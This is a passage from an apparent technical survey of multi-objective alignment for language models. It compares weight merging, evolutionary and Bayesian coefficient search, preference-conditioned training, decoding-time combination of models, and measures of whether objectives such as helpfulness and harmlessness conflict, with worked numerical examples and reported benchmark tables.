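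The last column shows results for block merges, in which each of four blocks of layers has its own coefficients. Every linear merge is also a block merge, so a perfect search would do at least as well with the extra coefficients. Random search on Llama did worse with them, with hypervolume falling from 0.102 to 0.088 for two models and from 0.037 to 0.029 for three. With guided search, the block merges beat the linear ones in all four rows. The extra coefficients therefore help only if the search is good enough to set them.

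In one Qwen run, some merges beat both original models at both skills on the search questions. In the corresponding Llama run, no merge beat both originals at both skills.

### Learning a family of merges

A search produces a finite list of merges. Chen and Kwok (2024), in *Pareto Merging*, instead train a formula that turns any preference weights into a model:

θ(μ) = θ₀ + Σ λₖτₖ + Σ μₖMₖ.

The first two terms are an ordinary merge, which is the same for every user. Each Mₖ is a small correction that gains influence as the user cares more about task k. To limit the extra parameters, the method builds each correction as Mₖ = AᵀGₖB, where all tasks share two thin matrices, A and B, and only the r × r matrix Gₖ is specific to task k. With K tasks, a c × d weight matrix needs r²K + r(c + d) extra parameters. In the image model ViT-B/32, with corrections of rank r = 16 in the attention layers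 only, this adds 0.5% to the parameters, whereas a rewarded soup of two models has to store both.

Training repeatedly draws random preference weights, builds the matching model, measures its loss on each task and adjusts the corrections. It needs to combine the losses into one number, and a weighted sum would miss dents in the front. Chen and Kwok therefore use Tchebycheff scalarisation, another spelling of the Chebyshev function from the first section. It chooses the model that minimises

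maxₖ μₖ(zₖ − Rₖ(θ)),

where zₖ is the ideal score on objective k. Only the largest weighted shortfall counts, so a model gains nothing by improving an objective on which it already does well. This makes training jerky, because the gradient comes from one objective at a time and changes abruptly when another becomes the worst. The smooth version replaces the maximum with

ρ log Σ exp(μₖgₖ / ρ),

where gₖ is the shortfall or loss on objective k and ρ sets the amount of smoothing. As ρ approaches zero, the formula approaches the maximum. With a large ρ, it behaves like a weighted sum and loses its advantage. For the full model (1, 0) and the middling model (0.4, 0.4), with equal weights and ρ = 0.1, the values are 0.50 and 0.37, so the middling model wins. With ρ = 1 they are 0.97 and 0.99, and the full model wins.

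The method can work without data if the loss for each task is the squared distance between the merged weights and that specialist's weights, after scaling the specialists' task vectors. This loss rises at the same rate in every direction, so the best trade-offs are weighted averages of the scaled specialists. Without the scaling, they would be the same merges as in a rewarded soup. Any improvement of the data-free version over rewarded soups must therefore come from the scaling or from varying only the attention layers.

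The other version builds on AdaMerging, which tunes merging coefficients to make the model's predictions on unlabelled images more confident, because confidence tends to go with accuracy. The images come from the test set, which gives AdaMerging an advantage over methods that don't use them.

Chen and Kwok merged a model for satellite images with one for traffic signs, using two versions of their method, one that needs no data and one that uses unlabelled images. They report that both versions gave much better trade-offs than rewarded soups. This can't hold at the ends of the range. For a user who cares only about satellite images, the data-free version reaches 92.3% accuracy and the other version 94.8%, but a rewarded soup would give that user the specialist model, which reaches 96.1%.

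They also merged eight specialist image models, which average 90.5% accuracy on their own tasks. The last column gives the average, across tasks, of each task's accuracy when that task has half of the total preference weight.

| Base method | Alone | With Pareto Merging, equal weights | With Pareto Merging, one task prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 69.1% | 69.2% | 71.0% |
| TIES | 72.4% | 72.4% | 74.1% |
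| AdaMerging | 80.1% | 84.9% | 85.5% |

For AdaMerging, 4.8 of the 5.4 points of improvement appear with equal weights, so most of the gain comes from having more trainable parameters rather than from adapting to preferences. Prioritising a task could even lower its score. Texture recognition scored 66.7% with equal weights but 64.0% when it had half the total weight. All these experiments used image classifiers, and Chen and Kwok leave language models to future work.

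### Separate coefficients for layers and prompts

In the earlier examples with two weights, a merge with a separate coefficient for each weight could reach the best balanced model. A language model has too many weights for that, but a developer can give each layer its own coefficient. With two ingredients, varying one global coefficient traces a single curve of scores. Varying a separate coefficient for each layer can reach a region around that curve, and the front may lie in that region but off the curve.

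*Evolutionary Soups* makes this argument and adds that the best coefficients also depend on the prompt. When a question is harmless, the harmlessness model has little to contribute, so the merge can give more weight to the helpfulness model. If the same user asks a dangerous question, the harmlessness model needs more weight. A merge fixed in advance uses the same coefficients for both questions.

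To measure the loss, the researchers tried many coefficients on each prompt and kept the best result. For users who weighted helpfulness and safety equally, this scored 12.4% higher than setting λ = μ. A real system would gain less, because picking the best of many answers raises the score even if the right coefficients are unpredictable. Users who cared only about helpfulness gained 6.4%, although setting λ = μ already gave them the helpfulness specialist.

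The system keeps one LoRA adapter per objective on a shared base model. At each layer, a small gating network takes the model's internal state as input and sets the adapters' mixing coefficients, which can be exactly 0 or 1. Because the mixture changes as the model runs, there is no single merged model, and all the adapters have to stay loaded.

An evolutionary algorithm trains the gating networks:

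1. Start with a population of 20 random gating networks for two objectives, or 40 for three.
2. Create new ones by combining the weights of existing networks and adding random changes.
3. Score all of them on a fresh sample of prompts and discard the dominated ones.
4. From the rest, repeatedly keep the network that adds the most hypervolume to those already kept, up to the population size. Return to step 2.

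The system uses the user's preference weights only at the end, to pick the evolved network that best fits them. Because the algorithm compares the score on each objective separately instead of a weighted sum, it can keep solutions in concave parts of the trade-off curve.

With LLaMA-2-7B as the base, Evolutionary Soups had a larger hypervolume than rewarded soups and the other adjustable methods on all three tasks tested. It also had more models that could add to its hypervolume, 20 or 40 per task, compared with 11 or 21 for the other methods. Its lead was small on summaries, where most methods' fronts lay close together. On an assistant task with three objectives, training a separate model for each preference did better than Evolutionary Soups. The search added 350 GPU-hours to the 152 needed to train the adapters.

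A further test on helpfulness and safety supports using separate coefficients for each layer. A gating network that adapted to the prompt but used the same coefficients in every layer produced one of the two weakest fronts, so adapting to the prompt was not enough by itself.

The paper's theorem adds little to this evidence. It states that flexible gating can reach a point that no merge with fixed coefficients dominates, but flexible gating can do this by copying any fixed merge on the Pareto front of fixed merges.

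### Accuracy against token cost

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which makes them more accurate but slower and more expensive. Developers often publish a quicker instruction-tuned version of the same model, so the two can be merged. The objectives of the merge are accuracy and a low token count, and researchers can measure both without a reward model.

Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, a benchmark of accuracy and token use, merged the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-4B, with 60% of the weight on Thinking:

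| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 22.0% | 27,238 |
| Merge | 20.0% | 12,092 |
| Instruct | 13.5% | 11,859 |

The merge keeps most of the accuracy that Thinking adds while using only 2% more tokens than Instruct. A developer choosing between the two originals at random would have to use Thinking for 76% of questions to match the merge's 20.0% accuracy, and would average about 23,600 tokens per question, about twice as many as the merge. The accuracies are less certain than the token counts. The half-point scores suggest that the test had 200 questions, in which case the merge and Thinking differ by only four answers.

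*Mixture-Trained Merging* reported a failure with a similar pair of models, but its goal was one model with two separate modes, whereas this merge only has to be a good intermediate. *GRIP* (So, Wu and Lin, 2026) notes that the model Kimi k1.5 also used an equal average of models trained on long and short reasoning.

GRIP asks whether finer control improves this trade-off. It gives each attention module and each feed-forward module of Qwen3-4B its own coefficient, plus two for the remaining parts, or 74 in total. All start at 80% Thinking. The current merge answers mathematics problems 16 times each. Wrong answers earn nothing, and correct ones earn

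1 − 0.4 · g(length),

where g rises from 0 to 1 as an answer gets longer than the other correct answers to the same problem. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the coefficients and leaves both models' weights frozen. For each module, it calculates how the reward would change if the weights moved towards Thinking or towards Instruct, and shifts the coefficient accordingly.

On five benchmarks that training hadn't used, the averages were:

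| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 76.0% | 10,856 |
| Instruct | 58.3% | 3,153 |
| Linear merge, 80% Thinking | 75.7% | 9,189 |
| SLERP merge, 80% Thinking | 76.5% | 9,272 |
| GRIP | 76.5% | 7,930 |

GRIP used 27% fewer tokens than Thinking and 14% fewer than SLERP, but its slight gain in accuracy over Thinking is not reliable because it depends on AIME25, a competition with only 30 problems, where GRIP solved two more. On the other four benchmarks, GRIP averaged about a point less than Thinking, and on code it scored 51.4% compared with Thinking's 56.0%.

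The experiments also show why one coefficient is too crude for this pair. Moving only the attention modules from Instruct to Thinking left accuracy between 69.0% and 72.2%. Moving only the feed-forward modules raised it from 61.2% to 78.2%, with the best result at 90% Thinking, and nearly tripled response length. That result, with the attention modules fixed halfway, is more accurate than GRIP. The researchers found it by trying settings on the benchmarks themselves, but it suggests that two well-chosen coefficients may provide much of the accuracy that 74 coefficients do.

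GRIP took 42 hours on eight GPUs and produced one compromise model. A developer who wanted a range would have to repeat the training with different penalties on length. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *AP-BMM*, search for a range directly, using the same pair of models, one coefficient per layer and Bayesian optimisation. They address two practical problems:

- With dozens of coefficients, a search wastes early tests on layers that hardly matter. AP-BMM first measures how much each layer's weights, and its activations on reasoning prompts, differ between the two models. It makes the statistical model more sensitive to the layers that differ most, and later results can override this starting guess.
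- Merges that reason at length take much longer to test, so GPUs that finish early would have to wait for the slowest test in a batch. AP-BMM gives each free GPU a new merge immediately. It includes the predicted scores of unfinished tests in the hypervolume calculation, so that it doesn't send two GPUs to the same part of the front.

When several candidates look promising, the method favours those predicted to fill wide gaps in the front. Chen and colleagues report that it achieves better coverage than searches with one or two global coefficients, even when those searches had twice the budget.

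### Overfitting the validation set

A search that tests many merges on the same questions will tend to pick merges that were lucky on them. Suppose 100 merges all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a developer tests each on 200 questions. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 points. If the errors were independent, the best-looking merge would score about 78%. Similar merges make similar mistakes, so the real exaggeration is smaller, but it grows as added coefficients make the merges more varied. AP-BMM runs this risk because it searches on AIME25 and GPQA-Diamond, which together have 228 questions. High scores on those questions can't establish that its merges would do as well on new ones.

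MAP's surrogate reduces the effect of luck because a quadratic with few unknowns can't fit every fluctuation in the scores. But it needs enough tested merges. With six merges and six unknowns per task, its predictions for other merges were worse than guessing the average score. Even a surrogate that predicts new merges well predicts only their scores on the validation questions.

The most direct safeguard is to keep some questions out of the search, as *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* does. Its guided search kept its lead over random search on the held-out 70% of questions, even though it had used only about 49 of the 164 problems in the code benchmark. The lead therefore wasn't just luck with the search questions, but this test doesn't show whether the merges would do well on a different kind of task.

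GRIP provides a harder test, since it trained only on mathematics and the benchmarks included science and code. For comparison, So and colleagues tuned the same 74 coefficients with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search, using the same training problems and goal. The resulting merge averaged 70.1% on the benchmarks, against GRIP's 76.5%. They attribute the gap to the feedback each method received. CMA-ES got one overall score per merge and had to infer which coefficients mattered, while GRIP got a separate signal for each coefficient. Overfitting could also explain the gap, and only a comparison with the CMA-ES merge's score on the training problems would distinguish the two explanations.

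Evolutionary Soups draws new prompts for every generation, so a gating network has to do well on many samples to survive. The paper bounds the chance that a network worse than its competitors by a margin δ survives one generation through luck:

2 exp(−2Dδ²),

where D is the number of prompts and scores run from 0 to 1. With 1,024 prompts, the bound is about 1% for a margin of 0.05. For margins below about 0.018 it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, so the procedure reliably removes bad networks but may not separate good ones from slightly worse ones.

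New prompts also can't prevent a search from exploiting flaws in the reward models, because the same reward models score every generation and the final results. The researchers acknowledge this risk but leave a full human evaluation to future work. On the helpfulness and safety task, they had a language model judge the answers, and its judgments closely matched the reward models' scores.

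## The case for getting trade-offs without merging weights

Better coefficients and better source models can improve a merge, but every merge still depends on the averaged weights producing a good model. A developer can avoid that dependence by training for the trade-offs directly, or by keeping the trained models separate and combining their predictions.

### Training at each preference

The most direct method is multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF), the standard scalarisation that earlier sections used as a benchmark. For a user with preference weights μ, it trains a model on the weighted reward Σ μᵢrᵢ, with the usual KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. This optimises the user's weighted reward directly, so the result doesn't depend on how models behave when averaged. But each set of weights needs its own training run, and reinforcement learning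 is often unstable. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the separate runs but replaces the reinforcement learning with MODPO, a version of DPO.

For a pair of answers, let h measure how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one:

h = log [π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)].

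DPO minimises −log σ(βh), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. MODPO takes pairs that annotators compared on one objective, say helpfulness, and a reward model for the other, say harmlessness. Its loss is

−log σ((β/μ₁) · h − (μ₂/μ₁) · m),

where m is the preferred answer's harmlessness score minus the rejected answer's. The subtracted term is called the margin. If the more helpful answer is also safer, the margin is positive and h has to be larger to reach the same loss, so training favours that answer more strongly. If it is less safe, the margin is negative and training favours it less.

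At the minimum of the loss, βh equals the difference in weighted reward, which is μ₁ times the helpfulness difference plus μ₂ times the harmlessness difference m. Suppose one answer leads by 1 point on helpfulness and trails by 2 on harmlessness. With μ = (0.8, 0.2), βh = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the model learns to favour the more helpful answer. With equal weights, βh = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the model learns to favour the other answer, even though annotators found it less helpful.

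In theory, MODPO and MORLHF have the same optimal models. MODPO can reuse one harmlessness reward model for every μ. Zhou and colleagues report that MODPO needed a third of MORLHF's computation and matched or beat the methods they compared it with, including averaging two DPO models on a safety task.

### Covering the front when preferences are unknown

MORLHF and MODPO need the preference weights before training, and a rewarded soup needs them before merging. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) argue that people often can't state their preferences as numbers. Their method, HaM, trains several policies together to maximise their joint hypervolume, and people then choose among the trained policies.

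Two copies of the earlier model B (0.6, 0.6) have a hypervolume of 0.36. Model A (0.9, 0.2) has a rectangle only half the size of B's, but replacing one copy of B with A raises the hypervolume to 0.36 + 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.42, where 0.12 is the overlap. HaM therefore rewards policies for being different from each other. Separate runs on randomly chosen weighted sums don't reward this difference, and may produce near-duplicates.

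HaM scores a policy on an objective by the log-probability the policy gives to the answers in a fixed dataset, with each answer weighted by its reward on that objective. It doesn't score answers that the policies write themselves. The method then rescales the scores so that a chosen reference point, −z, becomes zero. A larger z therefore favours more extreme policies. The formula has a term for every non-empty subset of the policies, or 31 terms for the five policies that the researchers normally train. To save memory, the policies share one network and differ only in its output layer.

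In tests on models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, HaM produced better fronts than Rewards-in-Context, a method that states the desired reward scores in the prompt. The researchers didn't test HaM against merging, because Rewards-in-Context had outperformed rewarded soups in earlier work.

### One model that takes the preference as input

Rewards-in-Context (RiC), introduced in 2024, trains a single model by supervised fine-tuning. It adds each training answer's reward scores to the prompt, so the model learns what kind of answer goes with which scores. RiC then converts a user's preference weights into target scores to put in the prompt. With J objectives, it sets the target to the maximum score for any objective whose weight is at least 1/J, and to a proportionally lower score for the others.

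If two rewards both run from 0 to 1, RiC prompts the model for scores of (1, 0.4) when a user's weights are μ = (0.8, 0.2), and for (1, 1) when the weights are equal. When the objectives conflict, few training answers will have scored (1, 1), so the model has to extrapolate. This may be one reason why raising the weight on an objective sometimes lowered RiC's score on it, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Meta-Aligner*.

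Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, puts the preference in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. It then trains the model by reinforcement learning on a reward with the same weights. Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model listed animals when told to be fully helpful, added a reminder about licences and local laws at an even balance, and refused when told to be fully harmless.

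Such a model needs practice with many preferences, and the researchers' main concern is which ones to choose. Training on a fixed mix can neglect a small group of users. If a change in the model raises the weighted score by 0.1 for 90% of preferences and lowers it by 0.1 for the rest, the average still rises by 0.08. MAESTRO therefore changes the mix as it trains:

1. Draw preferences for eight prompts, generate answers and score them. Replace each reward with its approximate rank in the batch, so that an objective doesn't dominate merely because its scale is larger.
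2. Shift the distribution of preferences towards those with low weighted scores.
3. Draw preferences for 64 prompts from the new distribution and train the model on them.

The distribution is a Dirichlet, which can concentrate on balanced preferences or on extreme ones. Using a distribution instead of the single worst preference keeps the target from changing abruptly. None of the three fixed distributions tested worked for every pair of objectives. The one concentrated on balanced preferences did best for harmlessness against helpfulness and worst for humour against helpfulness. One weakness is that the approach looks for low scores, not for shortfalls from the best attainable score, so it may devote training to preferences that no model could serve well.

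The researchers compared MAESTRO with merging on LLaMA-2-7B. The table gives average hypervolumes over five seeds, which are comparable only within a column:

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soup | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

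On the first two pairs, MAESTRO beat Bone Soup by 12% and 27%. It also did much better for its worst-served user, with a weighted score of 0.76 on the first pair, compared with 0.41 for Bone Soup and 0.29 for the rewarded soup. On summaries, MAESTRO and Bone Soup were level in hypervolume, but Bone Soup had a higher average inner product (0.65 against 0.60).

Bone Soup might have done better in its full form. Lee and colleagues left out its final step, which pushes the merged model away from the starting model, because the published code tunes that step on data that overlap with the training set. However, they chose a β of 0.7, which favoured Bone Soup because its front collapsed at 0.6 in their tests. MAESTRO also kept its lead over Bone Soup at all three learning rates they tried.

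A model trained this way can also respond to objectives it wasn't trained on. When the researchers took a model trained on one pair of objectives and changed only the prompt to name the other pair, its scores covered four to five times the range of the base model's scores with the same prompts. A rewarded soup would need another fine-tuned model for each new objective.

*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes MI-EPO, which builds on MO-ODPO. MO-ODPO also puts the preference in the prompt, but trains with DPO on answers the model has just written. MI-EPO addresses a problem the researchers found with MO-ODPO, whose answers to different preferences often received similar rewards, as if the preference had little influence.

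MI-EPO draws a preference μ, generates two answers, and has each reward model pick the better one. It applies the DPO loss once per objective, weighted by μ. It then adds a second loss that compares μ with another randomly drawn preference, μ′:

−log σ(β′ · [s(y, μ) − s(y, μ′)]),

where s(y, μ) is the log of the answer's probability under preference μ divided by its probability in the starting model, and β′ sets the strength of the comparison. Training changes only the μ′ term, which makes the answer less likely when the prompt states the wrong preference. This increases the mutual information between answers and preferences, meaning how much an answer reveals about the preference behind it. The added loss uses no rewards, so it can make answers differ but can't ensure that they differ in the right direction. The DPO losses have to do that.

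The researchers tested MI-EPO on Alpaca-7B for safety and on Qwen3-8B for an assistant task, with these hypervolumes:

| Method | Safety, two objectives | Assistant, two objectives | Assistant, three objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 1.19 | 0.68 | 1.82 |
| RiC | 1.13 | 0.46 | 2.00 |
| MO-ODPO | 1.54 | 1.68 | 3.12 |
| MI-EPO | 2.70 | 1.98 | 5.84 |

MI-EPO's hypervolume was at least twice that of the rewarded soup in every column, but the comparison didn't include Bone Soup. The rewarded soup's one advantage came with three objectives, where its rewards varied least among answers to the same preference. Xie, Ban and colleagues attribute this to fixing the model's weights for each preference, which avoids relying on the model to follow an instruction consistently.

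The rewarded soups in both tests used λ = μ. Better coefficients would probably raise their inner products more than their hypervolumes, since hypervolume doesn't depend on which user gets which model. The rewarded soup also had a larger hypervolume than RiC in four of the six columns, which weakens the argument for leaving merging out of the HaM experiments.

Single-model methods can be sensitive to their training setup too. MO-ODPO came second in all three MI-EPO tests, but when Lee and colleagues reimplemented it with LoRA on LLaMA-2-7B, its Pareto front collapsed. The original work used a larger model and full fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues suggest that the result depends mainly on how steerable the base model already is.

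Xu and colleagues supply the preference as a vector instead of putting it in the prompt. They add the vector to the network's last internal state, just before it predicts a token. A given preference therefore raises or lowers a given token's score by the same amount at every step. Their method performed about as well as a rewarded soup on one summarisation pair and produced better fronts on the assistant tasks. The base models were small, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

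### Combining predictions instead of weights

A developer who already has single-objective models can run them side by side and combine their predictions for each token. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derive a rule for doing this from the KL penalty used in training. With that penalty, the policy that is optimal for reward rᵢ has a known form:

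πᵢ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(rᵢ(y)/β).

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and each probability also depends on the prompt. In words, the best policy takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by an amount that grows with the reward. For a user's weighted reward, the best policy is therefore

π_μ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(Σ μᵢrᵢ(y)/β).

Because the preference weights sum to 1, π₀ can be written as the product of the terms π₀^μᵢ. Each of these can be grouped with the matching reward term, which gives

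π_μ(y) ∝ Π [π₀(y) · exp(rᵢ(y)/β)]^μᵢ ∝ Π πᵢ(y)^μᵢ.

The best policy for the weighted reward is thus a weighted geometric mean of the single-objective policies. Using it requires no further training or reward model evaluations, provided that all the policies started from the same model and used the same β.

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "dose" and "pharmacist", and every answer is one token long. The starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β = 1. The helpfulness reward is ln 9 for "dose" and 0 for "pharmacist", while the harmlessness reward is 0 for "dose" and ln 4 for "pharmacist".

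| Policy | "dose" | "pharmacist" |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Harmlessness | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss between the two | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.424 and √(0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.283, which become 0.6 and 0.4 after rescaling to sum to 1. Optimising the weighted reward directly gives the same answer, because ½ ln 9 = ln 3 and ½ ln 4 = ln 2 put the probabilities in the ratio 3 to 2.

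This result is exact for whole responses, but a real system can't compare every possible response, so it applies the rule one token at a time, ignoring what comes later. Suppose two models each give the opening words "Yes" and "No" a probability of 0.5. After "Yes", both models give the same probabilities to the possible continuations. After "No", one gives the two possible continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The geometric means of the continuation probabilities add up to 1 after "Yes" but only 2 × √0.09 = 0.6 after "No". The exact policy therefore starts with "Yes" 62.5% of the time (1/1.6), whereas the token-by-token rule does so 50% of the time.

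Shi and colleagues' method, multi-objective decoding, also picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling. In the example with medicines, it would always answer "dose" if the user put more than about 39% of the weight on helpfulness. A long answer can change more gradually, since different tokens switch at different weights.

The derivation also assumes that each policy is optimal for its reward. The researchers prove a bound on the loss when policies are only nearly optimal, but it grows with the largest error in the log-probability of a whole response. Small errors on each token can add up over a long answer.

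Despite these approximations, the method's front with LLaMA-2-7B was better than a rewarded soup's on all three pairs of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and generally better on summaries. With equal weights on all three assistant objectives, its overall reward was 12.8% higher than the soup's. MORLHF did better than the method on the harmlessness and humour pair, and MODPO was slightly ahead of it on a separate safety task. Shi and colleagues couldn't measure how far the combined predictions had drifted from the starting model, so some of the extra reward could come from exploiting the reward models. They offer sample answers as evidence against this.

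Averaging weights and combining predictions are equivalent if the models differ only in their final linear layer. If the models differ in other layers, the two methods give different results, and the researchers prove that averaged weights can miss the optimal policy. Combining predictions also works for models of different sizes, as long as they share a vocabulary, but every model has to run for every token.

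In one test, the researchers combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter assistants. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1 on code, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone, and it outscored each of the three models on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With nearly equal weights, it scored 22.0 on code, below all three models. The coding model had gone through supervised fine-tuning only, so the derivation doesn't directly cover this case.

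### Merging first, then steering

In *Merge and Guide*, Xie and colleagues object to both main alternatives to merging. They argue that language models respond poorly to small numerical differences in a prompt, and that multi-objective decoding takes too much memory and depends too heavily on the single-objective models. They also consider merging too indirect, because a change in the weights passes through the whole network before it affects the output. Their method creates a merged model for the user's preference and then adjusts that model's choice of each token.

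The first stage uses Bone Soup to build the base model. The second needs value models, which predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. The researchers train one per objective, by showing it partial answers and having it predict the reward that the complete answer received. Each value model scores every possible next token in one pass. They average the weights of the value models using the user's preference weights, and the system then picks the token with the highest value of

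π(token) · exp(γ · V(token)),

where π is the merged base model, V is the merged value model and γ sets the strength of the guidance. They also test an implicit version that needs no separately trained value models. It replaces V with the log-ratio between the probabilities of a merged tuned model and those of the starting model.

Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their values are 0.2 and 0.7. With γ = 0.5, multiplying each probability by exp(γ × value) gives 0.66 and 0.57, so the first token still scores higher. With γ = 1, the scores are 0.73 and 0.81, and the guidance changes the choice. If the base model had given the tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the second token's value would have to be about 4.6 higher than the first's to change the choice at γ = 1. Guidance can do little when the base model gives very low probabilities to the tokens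 a user would want.

That is why Xie and colleagues build a new base model for each preference. In summarization experiments, they steered three fixed models at a range of strengths: a supervised model, one tuned for faithfulness and one tuned for summary quality. Each produced only a small range of trade-offs, whereas merged base models produced a much wider one.

Merge-and-Guide still averages weights, both in the base model and in the value models. The researchers therefore tested whether the value models have linear mode connectivity. They used merged value models to steer a base model and measured the rewards of its answers. For helpfulness against harmlessness and helpfulness against humour, the rewards were higher than the scores interpolated between the endpoints. For faithfulness against summary quality, a few points were slightly lower.

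## Do the objectives conflict?

A range of models adds little if one model can improve every objective at once, so developers would like to know before training whether their objectives conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether two measurements that take little compute can predict this.

### Two measurements made before training

The conflict rate is the share of answer pairs, excluding ties, in which the better answer on one objective is the worse answer on the other. Calculating it requires only the labels in the dataset. The score correlation also requires a starting model, which in this study was trained on the answers preferred for helpfulness. The model answers each of 400 test prompts once, a reward model called ArmoRM scores the answers on both objectives, and the researchers correlate the two sets of scores.

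Tsoi and Dönmez paired helpfulness with seven other objectives, four from HelpSteer, a dataset scored by people, and three from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored. For each pair, they trained MODPO models at five or six weights, with the weight on helpfulness ranging from 10% to 80% or 90%. For verbosity, they trained once towards longer answers and once towards shorter ones. The last two columns show the number of weights at which both average scores were higher than the starting model's, first with ordinary decoding and then with a control on repetition.

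| Paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Both improved | Both improved, repetition controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.98 | 0.03 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.91 | 0.07 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer) | −0.16 | 0.23 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Concision (HelpSteer) | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
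| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

With ordinary decoding, Tsoi and Dönmez count only two successes for complexity and none for concision, presumably because the other gains were within sampling error.

Correctness did not conflict with helpfulness, as both measurements had suggested. Across the five models, helpfulness rose from 0.621 to between 0.668 and 0.702, and correctness rose from 0.636 to between 0.674 and 0.706. The model with only 10% of its weight on helpfulness scored highest on both, so it is the best choice even for a user who cares mainly about helpfulness. The same happened with coherence. For these pairs, letting users adjust the weights would only give them access to worse models.

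Concision did trade off against helpfulness. With 10% of the weight on helpfulness, verbosity fell from 0.420 to 0.282, but helpfulness also fell, from 0.621 to 0.573. With 80%, helpfulness rose to 0.696 and verbosity to 0.520. The conflict rate predicted this trade-off, but the correlation between concision and helpfulness was slightly positive, because the starting model's shorter answers tended to score a little higher on helpfulness.

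### Long answers and repeated text

All three UltraFeedback pairs looked compatible beforehand, but the score for the objective paired with helpfulness fell at every weight. Truthfulness, for example, dropped from 0.602 to between 0.419 and 0.507. Helpfulness also fell in 13 of the 15 models. Losses on both objectives suggest a problem with the training, the decoding or the scoring rather than a trade-off.

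The trained models' answers were very long and repetitive. They averaged 599 to 972 words, compared with 234 for the starting model, and about 90% or more repeated some four-word sequence. Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers from the same models with a repetition penalty and a ban on repeating any four-token sequence. The UltraFeedback answers became 59% shorter, and their scores rose by about 0.14 on helpfulness and 0.13 on the other objective. Honesty and instruction following now improved together with helpfulness at every weight. Part of the apparent conflict therefore came from decoding and scoring.

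Truthfulness still fell, from 0.595 to between 0.543 and 0.574, while helpfulness rose from 0.442 to about 0.55. On HelpSteer, controlling repetition barely changed the average scores, but it changed the result for verbosity because the starting model's helpfulness dropped slightly while the trained models' rose. With repetition controlled, correlation seems a poor guide to whether objectives conflict. Complexity and verbosity improved alongside helpfulness at every weight despite correlations near zero, while truthfulness did not improve alongside helpfulness at any weight despite a correlation of 0.81.

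These results don't prove that the UltraFeedback objectives are compatible. The control changed the length, wording and content of the answers as well as the repetition, and ArmoRM scored both versions. The new answers may be better, or ArmoRM may simply penalise repetition. The trained models' answers were still two to three times as long as the starting model's, and reward models often favour longer answers. Tsoi and Dönmez say that an independent evaluator is needed to settle the question.

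They also trained each model only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. They used one 7-billion-parameter base model per dataset and balanced only two objectives at a time. They can't establish that GPT-4's labels caused the trouble with UltraFeedback, because those experiments also used a different base model and fewer training steps. The training setup mattered on HelpSteer too. When the researchers dropped training pairs longer than 512 tokens, the correctness measurements hardly changed, but at three of six weights both scores were below the starting model's.

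### Why a correlation can mislead

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for how one small training step on a weighted reward affects each objective:

change in Rₖ ≈ η · Σ μⱼ Cov(rₖ, rⱼ),

where η is the size of the step and Cov is the covariance between two rewards across different answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. An objective improves if answers with a high weighted reward also tend to score well on that objective.

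Two rewards can appear to conflict at one weighting and not at another. Suppose a model is trained for accuracy and brevity, and the two rewards have variances of 0.04 and 0.25 and a covariance of −0.06. Training raises a reward if the sum of its variance times its own weight and the covariance times the other reward's weight is positive, and lowers it if the sum is negative. With equal weights, the sum is 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01 for accuracy and 0.125 − 0.03 = 0.095 for brevity, so the model becomes briefer and less accurate. With 80% of the weight on accuracy, the sum is 0.02 for accuracy and 0.002 for brevity, so both improve.

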